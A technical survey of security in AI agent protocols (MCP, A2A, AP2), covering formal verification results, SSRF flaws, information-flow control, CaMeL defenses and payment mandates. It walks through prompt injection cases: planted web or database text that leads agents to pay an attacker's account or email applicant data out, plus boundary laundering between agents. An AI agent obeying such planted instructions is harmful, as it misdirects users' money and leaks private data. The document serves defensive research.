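| Wire format | Every message has a defined structure |
| Session lifecycle | The rules cover every state a session can reach |
| Composition safety | Security survives combination with another protocol |

Each principle becomes an invariant, a statement that must hold in every state the system can reach. For credentials it is:

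session_state[s] = CLOSED ⇒ credentials[s] = REVOKED

In words, if session s has closed, its credentials no longer work. To test this, Zheng and Zhang collected the rules from each protocol's documents, including 37 rules for MCP, and translated them into TLA+, a mathematical language for describing systems. A program called TLC explored every reachable state in a small model with two or three agents. Whenever it found a state that broke an invariant, it produced the sequence of steps that led there, which the researchers could turn into a test of real software.

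They found 33 violations in the five specifications, out of fewer than 55 possible, because they checked ACP-Cap against only seven of the principles. They also ran 42 tests on official SDKs and example servers, and report that these confirmed violations in real software. They are withholding the details, including how many tests failed, while developers work on fixes.

The 33 violations are not all the same kind of problem. Zheng and Zhang use four classes:

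- Breach of a requirement. MCP states that servers must sanitize the output of tools, but its reference SDK does not do this at all.
- Departure from a recommendation. MCP advises servers to make tokens expire and to replace them regularly.
- Stricter standard. A2A has no rule limiting what an agent may delegate, so an agent that delegates too much breaks only the researchers' principle.
- Missing layer. ANP barely defines the format of its messages.

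Only the first class shows that software violates its specification. The paper does not report how many of the 33 violations fall into each class. Of its nine examples, two breach a requirement, both in MCP. The total is therefore better evidence that the specifications leave a lot out than that developers ignore them.

The invariants are also simpler than the principles behind them. The auditing invariant requires at least as many records as messages, which a server could satisfy with blank records. The results are already out of date for MCP. The paper, from March 2026, lists the original 2024 specification as its source, although it also discusses rules added later. The July revision removed sessions, so the invariant about credentials no longer applies to anything in MCP.

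### Tests that include a dishonest partner

Specifications that change this often need automatic conformance tests, which check software against each rule and can run again after every release. The most common kind of test connects a client to a server that follows the rules and confirms that the two can communicate. The vulnerable Python SDK could pass such tests because its flaw appeared only when the server sent false information. A better test would give the client metadata from the wrong issuer and pass only if the client stopped before sending a credential.

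The same tests could cover every SDK. In 2026 both the Python and the TypeScript SDK turned out to forward private data when a server redirected them to a different website. A shared test could have caught the problem in both.

The flaws above suggest that the tests should also use default settings and cover every path that a client still accepts, including deprecated ones. Default settings matter because a check that developers have to turn on protects few people. Writing these tests is mainly engineering work, and AI agents can probably do much of it.

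Rules that depend on what a text means are much harder to test. "Sanitize tool outputs" has no definite pass or fail, because the same sentence may be useful information in one task and a malicious instruction in another. Zheng and Zhang tested whether an SDK does anything to the text, but such a test can't show whether the result is safe. Either the specification needs a more precise rule or researchers need a way to measure partial success, such as how often a given model follows planted instructions after the text is sanitized.

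### Two protocols and the bridge between them

Composition safety, the last of the 11 principles, concerns software that connects protocols. Suppose B's company can reach the payment service C through either MCP or A2A, and uses a program called a bridge to convert requests from one protocol to the other. When B pays through MCP, its host asks the user for approval first. A2A has no rule about consent, so if the bridge sends the payment over A2A, C charges the card without anyone asking the user. The MCP host has not skipped a required step, because it never ran the payment tool.

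Zheng and Zhang built five models of combined protocols and checked 21 invariants, of which 20 failed. Chains of MCP servers, in which one server passes requests to another, did worst, failing all five of their invariants. For example, a credential meant for the first server could reach the second. Zheng and Zhang consider these chains the most widely deployed of the five combinations. In another model, text returned by a tool led an agent to delegate more authority than it had.

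They stress that analyzing each protocol separately would have missed all 20 violations. This is partly true by definition, because the invariants describe a bridge that exists only in the combined models. No protocol specifies how a bridge should behave, so the researchers had to decide that themselves. Their result shows that the specifications permit an unsafe bridge, but not how many real bridges are unsafe. A careful developer could build one that asks for consent whichever way a payment goes.

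The open problem is to find conditions that guarantee a combination of protocols is safe. Cryptographers have some for older protocols. For instance, if every encrypted message carries a label naming its protocol, an attacker can't pass off a message from one protocol as part of another. Agents lack an equivalent, because a model reads text from both protocols together and may act on either.

A more modest goal is to prove what happens outside the model. Each protocol could specify the conditions a bridge must meet, such as never forwarding a credential and keeping any consent requirement attached to a request. A proof could then show that every bridge meeting these conditions preserves the user's approval, whatever the model does. The proof would have to hold for chains of any length, whereas TLC's search covered only two or three agents. Developers would also need to test that their bridge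 meets the conditions, since a proof about a specification would not have revealed the missing check in the Python SDK.

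## Malicious instructions relayed between agents: tracing where content came from

Requests passed between agents can carry instructions that neither the user nor any developer wrote. In October 2026, independent security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin published findings on such an attack, which he calls protocol pivoting. An agent reads a malicious instruction in a web page or document and passes it on as ordinary work, and the next agent obeys because the request comes from inside the system. The second agent might have refused the same command from an outsider, according to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, a summary on the Russian technology site iXBT.

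In the trip example, suppose the traveler also wants a hotel. B reads a hotel's web page where someone has planted an instruction for booking agents to send deposits to a certain account. B's model mistakes this for a booking rule and asks C to pay $180 to that account. C finds that B's credentials are valid and pays.

### What Mohiuddin found

*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists five organizations that fixed flaws Mohiuddin reported in their MCP servers: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's interministerial digital directorate (DINUM) and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. All five flaws were server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which the server sent a request to a web address supplied by an agent without checking where the address led. Such a server often runs inside a company's network, so anyone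 who influences the agent can direct the server to machines that outsiders can't reach.

Google gave a severity rating of 8.0 out of 10 to a flaw in versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of its MCP Toolbox for Databases. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), the software cleaned up its input but then followed redirects, in which one web address forwards a request to another, without checking the destination. Google added lists of allowed and blocked network addresses and a guard against DNS rebinding, where a domain name points to a harmless address during the check and to an internal one when the server connects.

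A JPMorgan server for searching documentation limited one of its two content-fetching tools to approved domains but let the other fetch any address. Mohiuddin describes this flaw as medium severity and says JPMorgan has deployed a fix. Weaviate now restricts the affected settings to Google's own hosts. iXBT's summary also lists a flaw in a tool from the security company Rapid7, which scored 2.7 and was fixed in September. According to Mohiuddin, five US federal government MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, still had open findings in early October.

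In May, Mohiuddin had argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code would make the same mistake, and the five fixes support this. JPMorgan had copied its component from an Amazon project, but the original never fetched the caller's address, so it did not have the flaw. To estimate how common the flaw is, we would also need to know how many servers Mohiuddin tested without finding it.

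They are also weak evidence that instructions spread between agents. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft that Mohiuddin submitted to the IETF in June, describes a pivot in four steps. An injected instruction reaches an agent. The agent calls an MCP tool on an internal service, then delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which inherits the first agent's trust. The second agent then negotiates with an outside service in the first agent's name. An unchecked address makes the MCP step dangerous but doesn't show that an instruction traveled from one agent to another. iXBT describes the findings as demonstrations of the whole attack, but the details behind the fixes concern single servers. The draft calls movement across protocols an area for further analysis.

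According to iXBT, Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec considers protocol pivoting essentially a form of prompt injection. He is right about how the attack starts, and the focus on boundaries between protocols is not new either. *Cross-protocol Attack Surface Analysis in Multi-agent AI Systems* (March 2026) had already examined weaknesses in software that translates between protocols such as MCP and A2A. The new name is still useful for defenders. Mohiuddin's *Protocol Pivoting* (May 2026) argues that each protocol's security model assumes the protocol operates alone. A company that thinks only of prompt injection may protect the agent that reads web pages but leave unprotected the agent that receives its messages.

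### A valid signature on a stranger's words

A signature shows who sent a message but not where its content came from. In the hotel example, B's signature on the payment request would be just as valid if the account number had come from the user. Revoking B's key wouldn't help, because nobody has stolen it. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) warns that if an agent doesn't keep the verified source of a message together with its content, it can't later apply rules that depend on the source.

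The same kind of check can be missing inside a single agent. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) reports that agent software from three companies accepted data in the form of a tool call without checking that the model had produced it. Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi found the pattern and presented it at the Black Hat security conference in August. In several of the attacks the model never ran, so its instructions and content filters had no effect.

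Exploiting the three flaws required different levels of access. A remote user with a valid login could exploit the Amazon Web Services flaw, which has a score of 8.6, whereas the Vercel attack needed untrusted code already running in the agent's sandbox. All three companies released fixes. As of August 5, a comparable shortcut remained in Strands, the open-source code that the researchers say Amazon built its service on. These flaws are easier to repair than the problem in the hotel case, because software can record whether a model produced a call more easily than it can record which text led the model to produce it.

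### A conversation without an owner

A stranger's words can also reach an agent through its conversation history. An A2A agent can keep a history across several tasks, including the user's preferences and earlier approvals, and a context identifier shows which history a new message belongs to. Lotfi and colleagues found that A2A ties each task to the client that created it but does not tie the context to any client. A client may start a new task in an existing context by sending the context's identifier, and the server checks only that the task and context are consistent.

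Suppose A and another client, D, both have accounts with B. If D learns the identifier of A's conversation, D can add a task to that conversation. B answers D using A's history, which may reveal the traveler's plans. D's message also stays in the history, where it can influence B's later work for A. For example, D could write that the traveler has agreed to pay deposits to a particular account, and B would later read this as part of the traveler's own conversation.

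D needs the identifier. Nobody can realistically guess a long random one, but identifiers tend to end up in logs, and other participants in the conversation see them.

Lotfi and colleagues propose an ownership check. When a client opens a context, the server records that client as the owner. When a later message names the context, the server checks that the authenticated sender is the owner or someone the owner has allowed to share it. If not, the server returns an authorization error without using the history. The researchers checked this repair, like others they propose, with formal models.

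The check stops D but not text from the hotel page, because B is a legitimate participant and the server accepts anything B copies into the history. The check is also only as precise as the credentials. If A uses one login at B for all its customers, A owns every conversation, and the check won't detect it if A mixes up two travelers. A history therefore needs a recorded source for each entry as well as an owner.

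### How labels follow data

Information-flow control is a way to keep such records and act on them. Access control decides whether an agent may use a tool, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains, while information-flow control tags data with its provenance and follows it through the system. The idea dates from the 1970s. For an agent it works like this:

1. Label. When data arrives, the software around the model records its source. The hotel page gets the label "hotel.example", the domain that TLS confirmed, and the traveler's message gets the label "user".
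2. Propagate. Anything computed from labeled data inherits the labels, including notes that the agent saves in its memory.
3. Check. Before a sensitive action, a program outside the model compares the labels with a policy and allows or blocks the action. A prompt injection can't talk this program out of its rule, because the program doesn't interpret text.

Let S(x) be the set of sources that influenced a value x. If the agent computes z from x and y, then

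S(z) = S(x) ∪ S(y)

If B multiplies the hotel's deposit per night by the traveler's number of nights, the result has both sources, {hotel.example, user}. C's company might accept that for an amount, as long as the amount is below the traveler's limit. For the account to be paid, it could require

S(account) ⊆ {user, payee directory}

where the directory is a list of verified businesses. In the attack, S(account) = {hotel.example}, so the check fails and C doesn't pay.

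Labels can also protect secrets. Let R(x) be the set of parties who may read x. A message that combines x and y may go only to R(x) ∩ R(y), the parties who may read both. If only the user and the airline may read her passport number, B can't include it in a message to the hotel, even if the rest of the message is public.

Language models make the propagation step difficult because a model processes everything in its context together, and ordinary software can't tell which sentence led to which output. The safe assumption is that every sentence influenced everything that followed. Under that assumption, once B's model has read the hotel page, every later output carries the hotel's label, including the decision to call C. A strict policy would then block every payment for the rest of the trip.

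### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids much of this problem by using two models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a privileged model that plans from the user's request and a quarantined model that reads untrusted data but has no tools. If B used CaMeL, the privileged model would write a short program before B opened the hotel page. The program would fetch the page, get the price, and book the room if the price was at most $300. The quarantined model would read the page and return the price. A custom interpreter would run the program, track where each value came from, and check the policy before every tool call.

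A planted sentence can't add a payment to this program, because the privileged model wrote the program without that sentence in its input. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). It means the agent's actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can still decide which branch of the plan runs. If the hotel page gives a false price of $290, the program books the room. And if the plan is to pay whatever account the page lists, an attacker can redirect the payment by changing the account number. Blocking that requires a policy on payees like the one above.

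### Three secure agents and one successful attack

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether CaMeL still works when agents give each other tasks. They gave CaMeL to three GPT-5.2 agents: an orchestrator that assigns tasks, one that queries a database and one that sends notifications. The user asked for a summary of all job applicants to go to Julie on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

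The database agent and the orchestrator followed their original plans. The orchestrator's quarantined model summarized the database records, and the orchestrator put the summary in its instruction to the notification agent. The notification agent treated that instruction as coming from its user, so its privileged model read all of it. The privileged model then wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent treated as untrusted became trusted when it reached the next.

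They also prove that the problem is general for systems in which agents form a hierarchy and call each other as tools. If such a system has at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will break control-flow integrity by causing an agent to receive untrusted data as an instruction. The proof assumes that agents can use any of their tools and pass the result to any other. If the agent with the untrusted tool has another agent below it, a user can ask it to read the data and then write the lower agent an instruction based on that data. If it has only an agent above it, a user can ask the higher agent to call it twice and base the second instruction on the first answer.

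The proof shows only that at least one vulnerable request exists. Running CaMeL in each agent still prevents attacks that must change the plan of the agent that reads the data. The researchers tried one such attack from earlier work five times, and it failed each time.

Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives every call between agents two channels. One carries an instruction that the receiving agent's privileged model may read, and the other carries named values that the model's program can use but the model itself can't see. If A, B and C used multi-CaMeL, B could send C the instruction "pay the deposit to the account provided" and put the amount and the account number in the second channel. The interpreter blocks any call whose instruction depends on a tool's output. It also keeps each value's provenance when the value moves to another agent, so C could apply a rule about payees.

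### What the protection achieves and what it costs

To measure this, the researchers adapted AgentDojo, a widely used set of prompt injection tests, to test groups of agents. Their version, MultiAgentDojo, splits the tools for email, banking, travel and similar work among two to four agents under an orchestrator. Each model faced 949 attacks in each setup, and the table shows the share that succeeded.

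| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Two older models account for most of the 12.9% average. The difference between the last two columns is about nine attacks out of 4,745. All of them involved boundary laundering, which fits the explanation. But the benchmark leaves little room for improvement, so multi-CaMeL's main advantage is its guarantee.

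GPT-5.5's 0.0% without any protection reflects the benchmark's limits more than the model's security. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack system, consistently got around GPT-5.5's defenses, and MultiAgentDojo doesn't include an adaptive attacker of this kind. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also found AgentDojo tests in which the planted text replaced information the agent needed, such as the contents of a bill it was supposed to pay, so no agent could complete the task. This mainly distorts measurements of how well agents work during an attack.

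The experiments used no policies on data. They show whether planted text could change which actions the agents took, not whether it could put a false account number into a payment already in the plan.

The researchers measured how much the defenses reduce task completion on AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator divides professional tasks among four agents. They excluded 29 tasks that nobody could complete as written, leaving 112. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, CaMeL lowered it by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85. Most of the loss therefore comes from CaMeL itself, and protecting the boundaries between agents adds little. A total loss of about 14 points is a lot for a company whose agents already make mistakes, though the researchers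 call it modest for strong models. It is encouraging that better models lose less.

CaMeL also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, because the privileged model must write a program to handle output it will never see. The researchers added format descriptions to both benchmarks, which takes little work for a fixed set of tools. It is harder when A has just found B and B answers in ordinary language.

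SC Media's 2026 article *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* reports that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or the two-model pattern behind it. It also describes the threat as still mostly theoretical, though growing. A Google study of public web pages found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025.

### After a model rewrites the text

In the job applicant experiment, the planted instruction still worked after a model had summarized the records, so a summary can't be treated as clean just because its wording is new. But it is hard to decide how to label it. Suppose B summarizes ten hotel pages, one of them malicious. Under the union rule, the summary has ten sources, and C can't tell which one supplied the account number.

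One alternative is to estimate how much each source influenced an output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests soft labels, which would show how much information an output carries about each source. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes other systems that try to trace influence through the model itself or to detect when an untrusted source has affected a sensitive part of a tool call. These estimates can be wrong, and an attacker can look for wording that influences the model while keeping the estimate low. Soft labels also need a threshold for how much influence is safe, and nobody knows where to set it for an action such as a payment.

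*SafeFlow* (2026) builds a graph of how data moves between agents and looks for paths from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. It then applies fixed rules to the graph to make a decision. But a language model helps to build the graph and can produce different evidence in different runs, so the same attack might fail in one run and succeed in another.

Restricting what the quarantined model can return helps more than improving the estimate. If it may return only a whole number between 0 and 650, its output can't contain an instruction, though the number may be false. Prices, dates and yes-or-no answers can all be restricted this way. But many tasks need free text, such as explaining why one hotel suits the traveler better than another. No known method for free text both keeps labels precise and guarantees that it hasn't missed an influence.

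### Labels from another company

Multi-CaMeL relies on every agent in the system using a shared interpreter. An administrator can arrange this within one company, but if B and C belong to different companies, C has to decide whether to trust a label that B's software wrote. B could deliberately mislabel the hotel's account number as "user", or accidentally lose the label when copying the number into a note.

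TLS lets B verify that the page came from hotel.example, but B can't prove this to C by forwarding a record of the connection. Both ends of a TLS connection share the keys that protect the data, so B could have made up the record, and C couldn't tell. There are three ways around this. The hotel could sign its rates and payment details so that C could check them directly, but few websites do this today. C could fetch the page itself, which is slow and works only for public pages that haven't changed. Or B could use hardware attestation to show that it runs an honest labeling program, which brings back the problems of attesting agents.

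Companies would also have to agree on what the labels mean. "Trusted" is too vague, because a source may be reliable for one purpose but not another. The hotel is the best authority on its room rate but a poor one on whether the traveler has approved a payment. If the label only names the source and the receiver decides how far to trust it, companies don't need a shared scale of trust. But the receiver then needs rules for sources it has never heard of, and an agent on the open web won't have heard of most sources.

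### Labels that block too much

If a policy stops an agent from acting on anything it read online, the agent can't do much useful work. The traveler wants B to use web pages to choose a hotel, so those pages have to influence the booking. B could ask her before each action based on a web page, but she would soon stop reading the questions.

More precise rules can reduce the number of questions. *Language-Based Agent Control* lets an agent that handles untrusted data use tools, and restricts its calls only after it has read that data. B could check the traveler's calendar freely before opening the hotel page, but could not send her calendar elsewhere afterward. This is less rigid than CaMeL's quarantined model, which never has tools, but B has to do its sensitive work before it opens the page.

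Every usable system also needs exceptions, such as treating an account number as trusted once it matches an entry in the payee directory. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which develops a mathematical language for describing agents, points out that designers often weaken such systems' guarantees on purpose to keep them usable, and that reviewers should examine the places where they do. A proof that labels propagate correctly gives little assurance if a developer has added an exception for "text that the model considers harmless".

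These choices are hard to compare using published results. A fair test would run several designs on the same tasks and policies, against an attacker that adapts to each design, and measure successful attacks, completed tasks and the number of questions to the user. *Language-Based Agent Control* proposes standard benchmark policies that work across different agents, which would be a step toward such a test.

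### What a message should carry

Neither MCP nor A2A needs to include a complete history of every sentence. For the hotel payment, a small set of fields attached to each value would let C apply most of the rules above:

| Field | Value for the account number | How C can use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role | Data | Keep it away from the model that plans |
| Source | hotel.example, with the time | Apply the rule on payees |
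| Observer | B | Decide whether to believe the stated source |
| Change | Extracted by a model | Treat it with more caution than an exact copy |
| Inputs | Hash of the page | Compare it with a saved copy of the page later |
| Readers | C only | Avoid passing it on |

B would sign these fields together with the message, so it couldn't easily deny later that it had named the hotel as the source. C should treat a value without these fields as untrusted data from B, since otherwise an attacker could leave them out.

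A2A messages already consist of parts that hold text, a file or structured data, so the fields could go on each part without a new message format. The "role" field is probably the most valuable, because multi-CaMeL gets its main guarantee from separating instructions from data. The field works only if C's software hides data from its planning model, and no message format can enforce that.

The fields can also expose private information. Source addresses can reveal a company's suppliers or the sites a traveler visited, and anyone who guesses which page B read can confirm the guess from the hash. B could send a general category such as "public web page" and keep the address in case of a dispute, but then C couldn't apply rules about particular domains. Researchers could test how much detail is necessary by removing one field at a time from a system like multi-CaMeL, then recording which attacks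 get through and which legitimate payments C can no longer approve.

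## The Agent Payments Protocol: proving what the user authorized

A record of where an account number came from would help C decide whether to pay, but it wouldn't show that the traveler agreed to the payment. Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to provide that proof. When agents make purchases over A2A, MCP or other protocols, AP2 adds mandates, which are signed records of what a user has approved.

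Payments needed proof of authorization early because customers already dispute charges. When a cardholder contests a charge, the bank and the card network look for evidence of what she approved. On an ordinary shopping site, that evidence is mostly a login and a click on "buy", which prove little if an agent did the clicking. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists what existing systems can't establish: whether the user authorized this particular purchase, whether the agent's request reflects what she wanted, and who is accountable if it doesn't. Software also already makes many payments. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 75 million transactions in a recent 30-day period on x402, a protocol for paying for web services.

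### From Google to the FIDO Alliance

Google announced AP2 on September 16, 2025. More than 60 firms supported the launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes three records in the first version: an Intent Mandate, a Cart Mandate and a Payment Mandate. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, has only a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate, and adds a procedure for purchases made when the user is absent.

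On April 28, 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would develop standards for agent payments, starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce* reports that Google is handing ownership of AP2 to the alliance. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to work with AP2. It wants Verifiable Intent to give shops, banks and card networks a shared record of what the user intended.

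Members from Mastercard and Visa chair FIDO's payments group. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a second group on agent authentication, and one of its vice-chairs is from Amazon. The groups aim to let users authorize agents without handing over passwords, and to keep purchases within limits users control. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* lists this work as under way, so AP2 is still a contribution to a future standard.

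AP2 is also at an early stage in practice. In August 2026, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues found no complete public deployment to test and had to build their own (*Beyond the Mandate*, 2026). The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which lets people buy from shops inside Google's AI products, supports AP2 as an extension. The extension applies only if both the shop and the shopping platform declare support for it (UCP, *AP2 Mandates*).

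### Two mandates and who reads them

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles. The shopping agent finds and buys products, and the merchant sells them. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment details, and the payment processor charges the user on the merchant's behalf. The trusted surface is the screen where the user approves a mandate, and no language model may control it. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to do all the checking.

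The Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. A closed mandate applies to one finished order. An open mandate lists conditions, called constraints, that a later order must meet.

### Buying shoes with the user present

Suppose a user asks for running shoes and her agent finds a pair for $89.

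1. Checkout. The merchant writes out the order, including the item, price and shipping terms, and signs it.
2. Drafting. The agent chooses a card from the credential provider's list and drafts both closed mandates. The Checkout Mandate contains the signed order and its hash. The Payment Mandate contains the same hash, the payee, the card and the amount.
3. Approval. The trusted surface displays the contents. The user confirms with her fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates with her key.
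4. Release of payment. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks the signature and issues a payment token for this order.
5. Order. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which checks that the order is the one it signed.
6. Charge. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order and charges the card. It signs a payment receipt, and the merchant signs a checkout receipt.

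If c is the signed order and H is the hash function, the two mandates must satisfy

checkout_hash = H(c) = transaction_id

where the checkout_hash is in the Checkout Mandate and the transaction_id is in the Payment Mandate. If someone raises the price or swaps the shoes, c changes and the hashes no longer match. The credential provider also doesn't need to learn what she bought, because the Payment Mandate contains only the hash. To stop anyone from guessing the order by hashing likely ones, AP2 requires randomness in the merchant's signature or in the order.

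### Buying shoes with the user away

Now suppose the pair costs $120 on Monday, and the user tells her agent to buy it if the price falls below $100.

1. On Monday the agent drafts two open mandates. The Checkout Mandate lists acceptable items and merchants. The Payment Mandate sets the maximum amount and contains a hash of the open Checkout Mandate. Both contain the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows.
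2. The user approves them on the trusted surface, which signs them, and she leaves.
3. On Wednesday the price drops to $89. The merchant signs an order, and the agent creates closed mandates for it and signs them with its own key.
4. The credential provider receives the open and closed Payment Mandates. It checks the user's signature, that the agent's key is the one she approved, and that the amount and payee meet her constraints. It then issues the token.
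5. The merchant does the same with the Checkout Mandates, checking the item and its own name against her lists. Payment and receipts follow as before.

A thief who copies an open mandate can't use it without the agent's key. But the agent could try to use it twice by ordering from two merchants at once. AP2 forbids a second use unless the first order has been rejected or the user allowed repeat purchases. It lets the credential provider reject overlapping mandates but doesn't require it to.

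The "user's signature" may not come from a key that the user controls. In one of AP2's two models, an outside issuer such as her bank gives her a credential, and she uses it to sign. In the other, the agent's provider obtains her approval on its own screen and signs with its own key. The second model is easier to set up, but if she later says the screen never appeared, the main evidence against her comes from the provider, which may be at fault.

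AP2 also leaves delegation between shopping agents out of scope. It could cover a purchase that the travel agent A makes directly, but A has no standard way to pass its mandate to B.

### What a machine can check

Consider a slightly fuller request: "good running shoes under $100, delivered by Friday". AP2 can express only part of it.

| Part of the request | Constraint in AP2 | Who checks it | What remains open |
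| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running shoes | A list of item identifiers | Merchant | Whether the agent listed suitable shoes |
| Under $100 | A maximum of 9,999 cents | Credential provider | Whether she meant to include tax and shipping |
| Delivered by Friday | None; a date constraint covers only the payment | Nobody | Whether the shoes arrive in time |
| Good | None | Nobody | What she considers good |

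The item list fixes the quantity and rejects extras, so a merchant can't add socks to the order. But if the agent finds a better pair on Wednesday that wasn't on Monday's list, that pair fails the check. AP2 doesn't require any particular constraint, so the agent could leave out the list. The merchant would then have no approved items to compare with the order, but it can call the user back to confirm.

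A formal language removes ambiguity only if everyone implements the same definition. AP2 defines the price limit in whole cents, but one example in its documentation gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If two companies read the number differently, a limit could be wrong by a factor of 100.

### A valid mandate for the wrong purchase

Aviv and colleagues showed how signatures can be correct even when the purchase is wrong. In their example, a user wants one camera for at most $50 and will be away when the agent buys it. The merchant claims that checkout may require up to $80, and the agent copies this range into the open mandate and leaves out the list of permitted payees. A second agent is supposed to warn the user about differences from her request, but an edited prompt has made it too lenient. The trusted surface shows the $80 maximum as extra room for checkout costs. The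 user approves it, and the merchant charges $80 for the same camera.

Nobody forged anything, and $80 is within the maximum that the user signed. No check compared the mandate with her original request. Aviv and colleagues recommend a fixed rule outside the model that rejects any maximum above her original limit, along with a screen that displays the exact maximum and states when the mandate allows any payee. The rule needs to get the $50 limit directly from the user. If the agent reports it, whoever manipulates the agent can change both the limit and the maximum.

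The signed records can also contain information from an unreliable source. AP2 describes the risk signals in a Payment Mandate as collected by the trusted surface, but Aviv and colleagues found that Google's sample code lets the shopping agent write them. A fraudster running their own agent could therefore report a stolen card as low risk and avoid an extra identity check.

Other gaps are ordinary software errors. Jiang and colleagues used a program called Tamarin to check formal models of four payment protocols, much as Zheng and Zhang did with TLC for MCP and A2A. They report 40 previously undocumented problems, ten of them in AP2. In one, Google's Python code compared merchants by name and website if their identifiers were empty, so a different merchant with the same name and website would pass. AP2 requires an identifier, but the documentation's examples of permitted merchants omit it.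 In another, the code didn't check that a payment belonged to the final order unless the developer supplied an optional value. The researchers confirmed both errors in the software, but they don't count any of the 40 problems as demonstrated vulnerabilities in live services.

### Who bears the loss

AP2 supplies evidence for the card networks but doesn't assign liability, and it leaves dispute resolution and record storage out of scope. The payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said at a FIDO conference that, for now, credit card regulation provides the protection against fraudulent purchases by agents (Biometric Update, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, 2026).

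The US Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use of a credit card to $50. A purchase doesn't count as unauthorized if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority from the cardholder. It is unclear how this law, which is about people, applies to software, but a user who signed a mandate would struggle to argue that her agent had no authority. If the agent buys uncomfortable shoes within her limits, she probably bears the loss unless the merchant accepts a return. The camera buyer has a better complaint because the merchant misled her agent, but the $80 limit she signed counts against her.

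Mandates can help users too. If the merchant sends a different pair, its signature on the order is evidence against it. If the credential provider releases $130 against a $100 limit, the user can show that the payment exceeded what she approved. The records are most useful when someone departs from the signed terms, but they may leave the user worse off than today when the terms themselves are wrong.

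Rinearson expects that people won't trust agent purchases in the long term without regulation. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* reports that the American Arbitration Association has introduced the Legal Context Protocol, which lets agents find the terms, governing law and dispute procedure for a transaction. The parties would then know where to take a dispute, but they would have no more evidence of what the user wanted.

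### Proof of the person and proof of the agent

A mandate doesn't necessarily identify the person who approved it. In AP2's example, the user's credential reveals only the last four digits of a card, its network and an identifier. The company Proof launched x401 to fill this gap. With x401, an online service can request proof of who authorized an agent, including facts such as the person's age or authority to sign for a company. A wine shop might use AP2 to check what the buyer approved and x401 to check that she is an adult. Proof plans to submit x401 to FIDO.

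Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, an agent signs its web requests with HTTP Message Signatures, as in Web Bot Auth, so that a merchant can recognize an agent that Visa has approved. This would help a store in Amazon's position tell a known shopping agent from an unknown bot. AP2 leaves that check to other protocols because it tries to limit what an agent can do whether or not anyone trusts it.

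### When people approve without reading

NIST warns that asking the user to confirm every purchase can cause consent fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests click "allow" just to keep working. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending login notifications until a tired victim accepts one. Fatigue also weakens signatures as evidence of what the user authorized, because a signature made without reading looks the same as a careful one.

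The available measurements support the warning, though they come from general agent use rather than shopping. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. The sample is small, and the behavior was self-reported. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and file systems. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of these, and prompts that didn't explain what a command would do contributed to 31.

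Alternatively, the user can approve a plan in advance. NIST mentions "flight plans", in which the user reviews an agent's intended actions together. AP2's open mandates do something similar for purchases. Users give a single approval more attention than the twentieth prompt of the day, but a mistake in it can affect every purchase that follows. AP2 recommends short expiry times and notifications for this reason.

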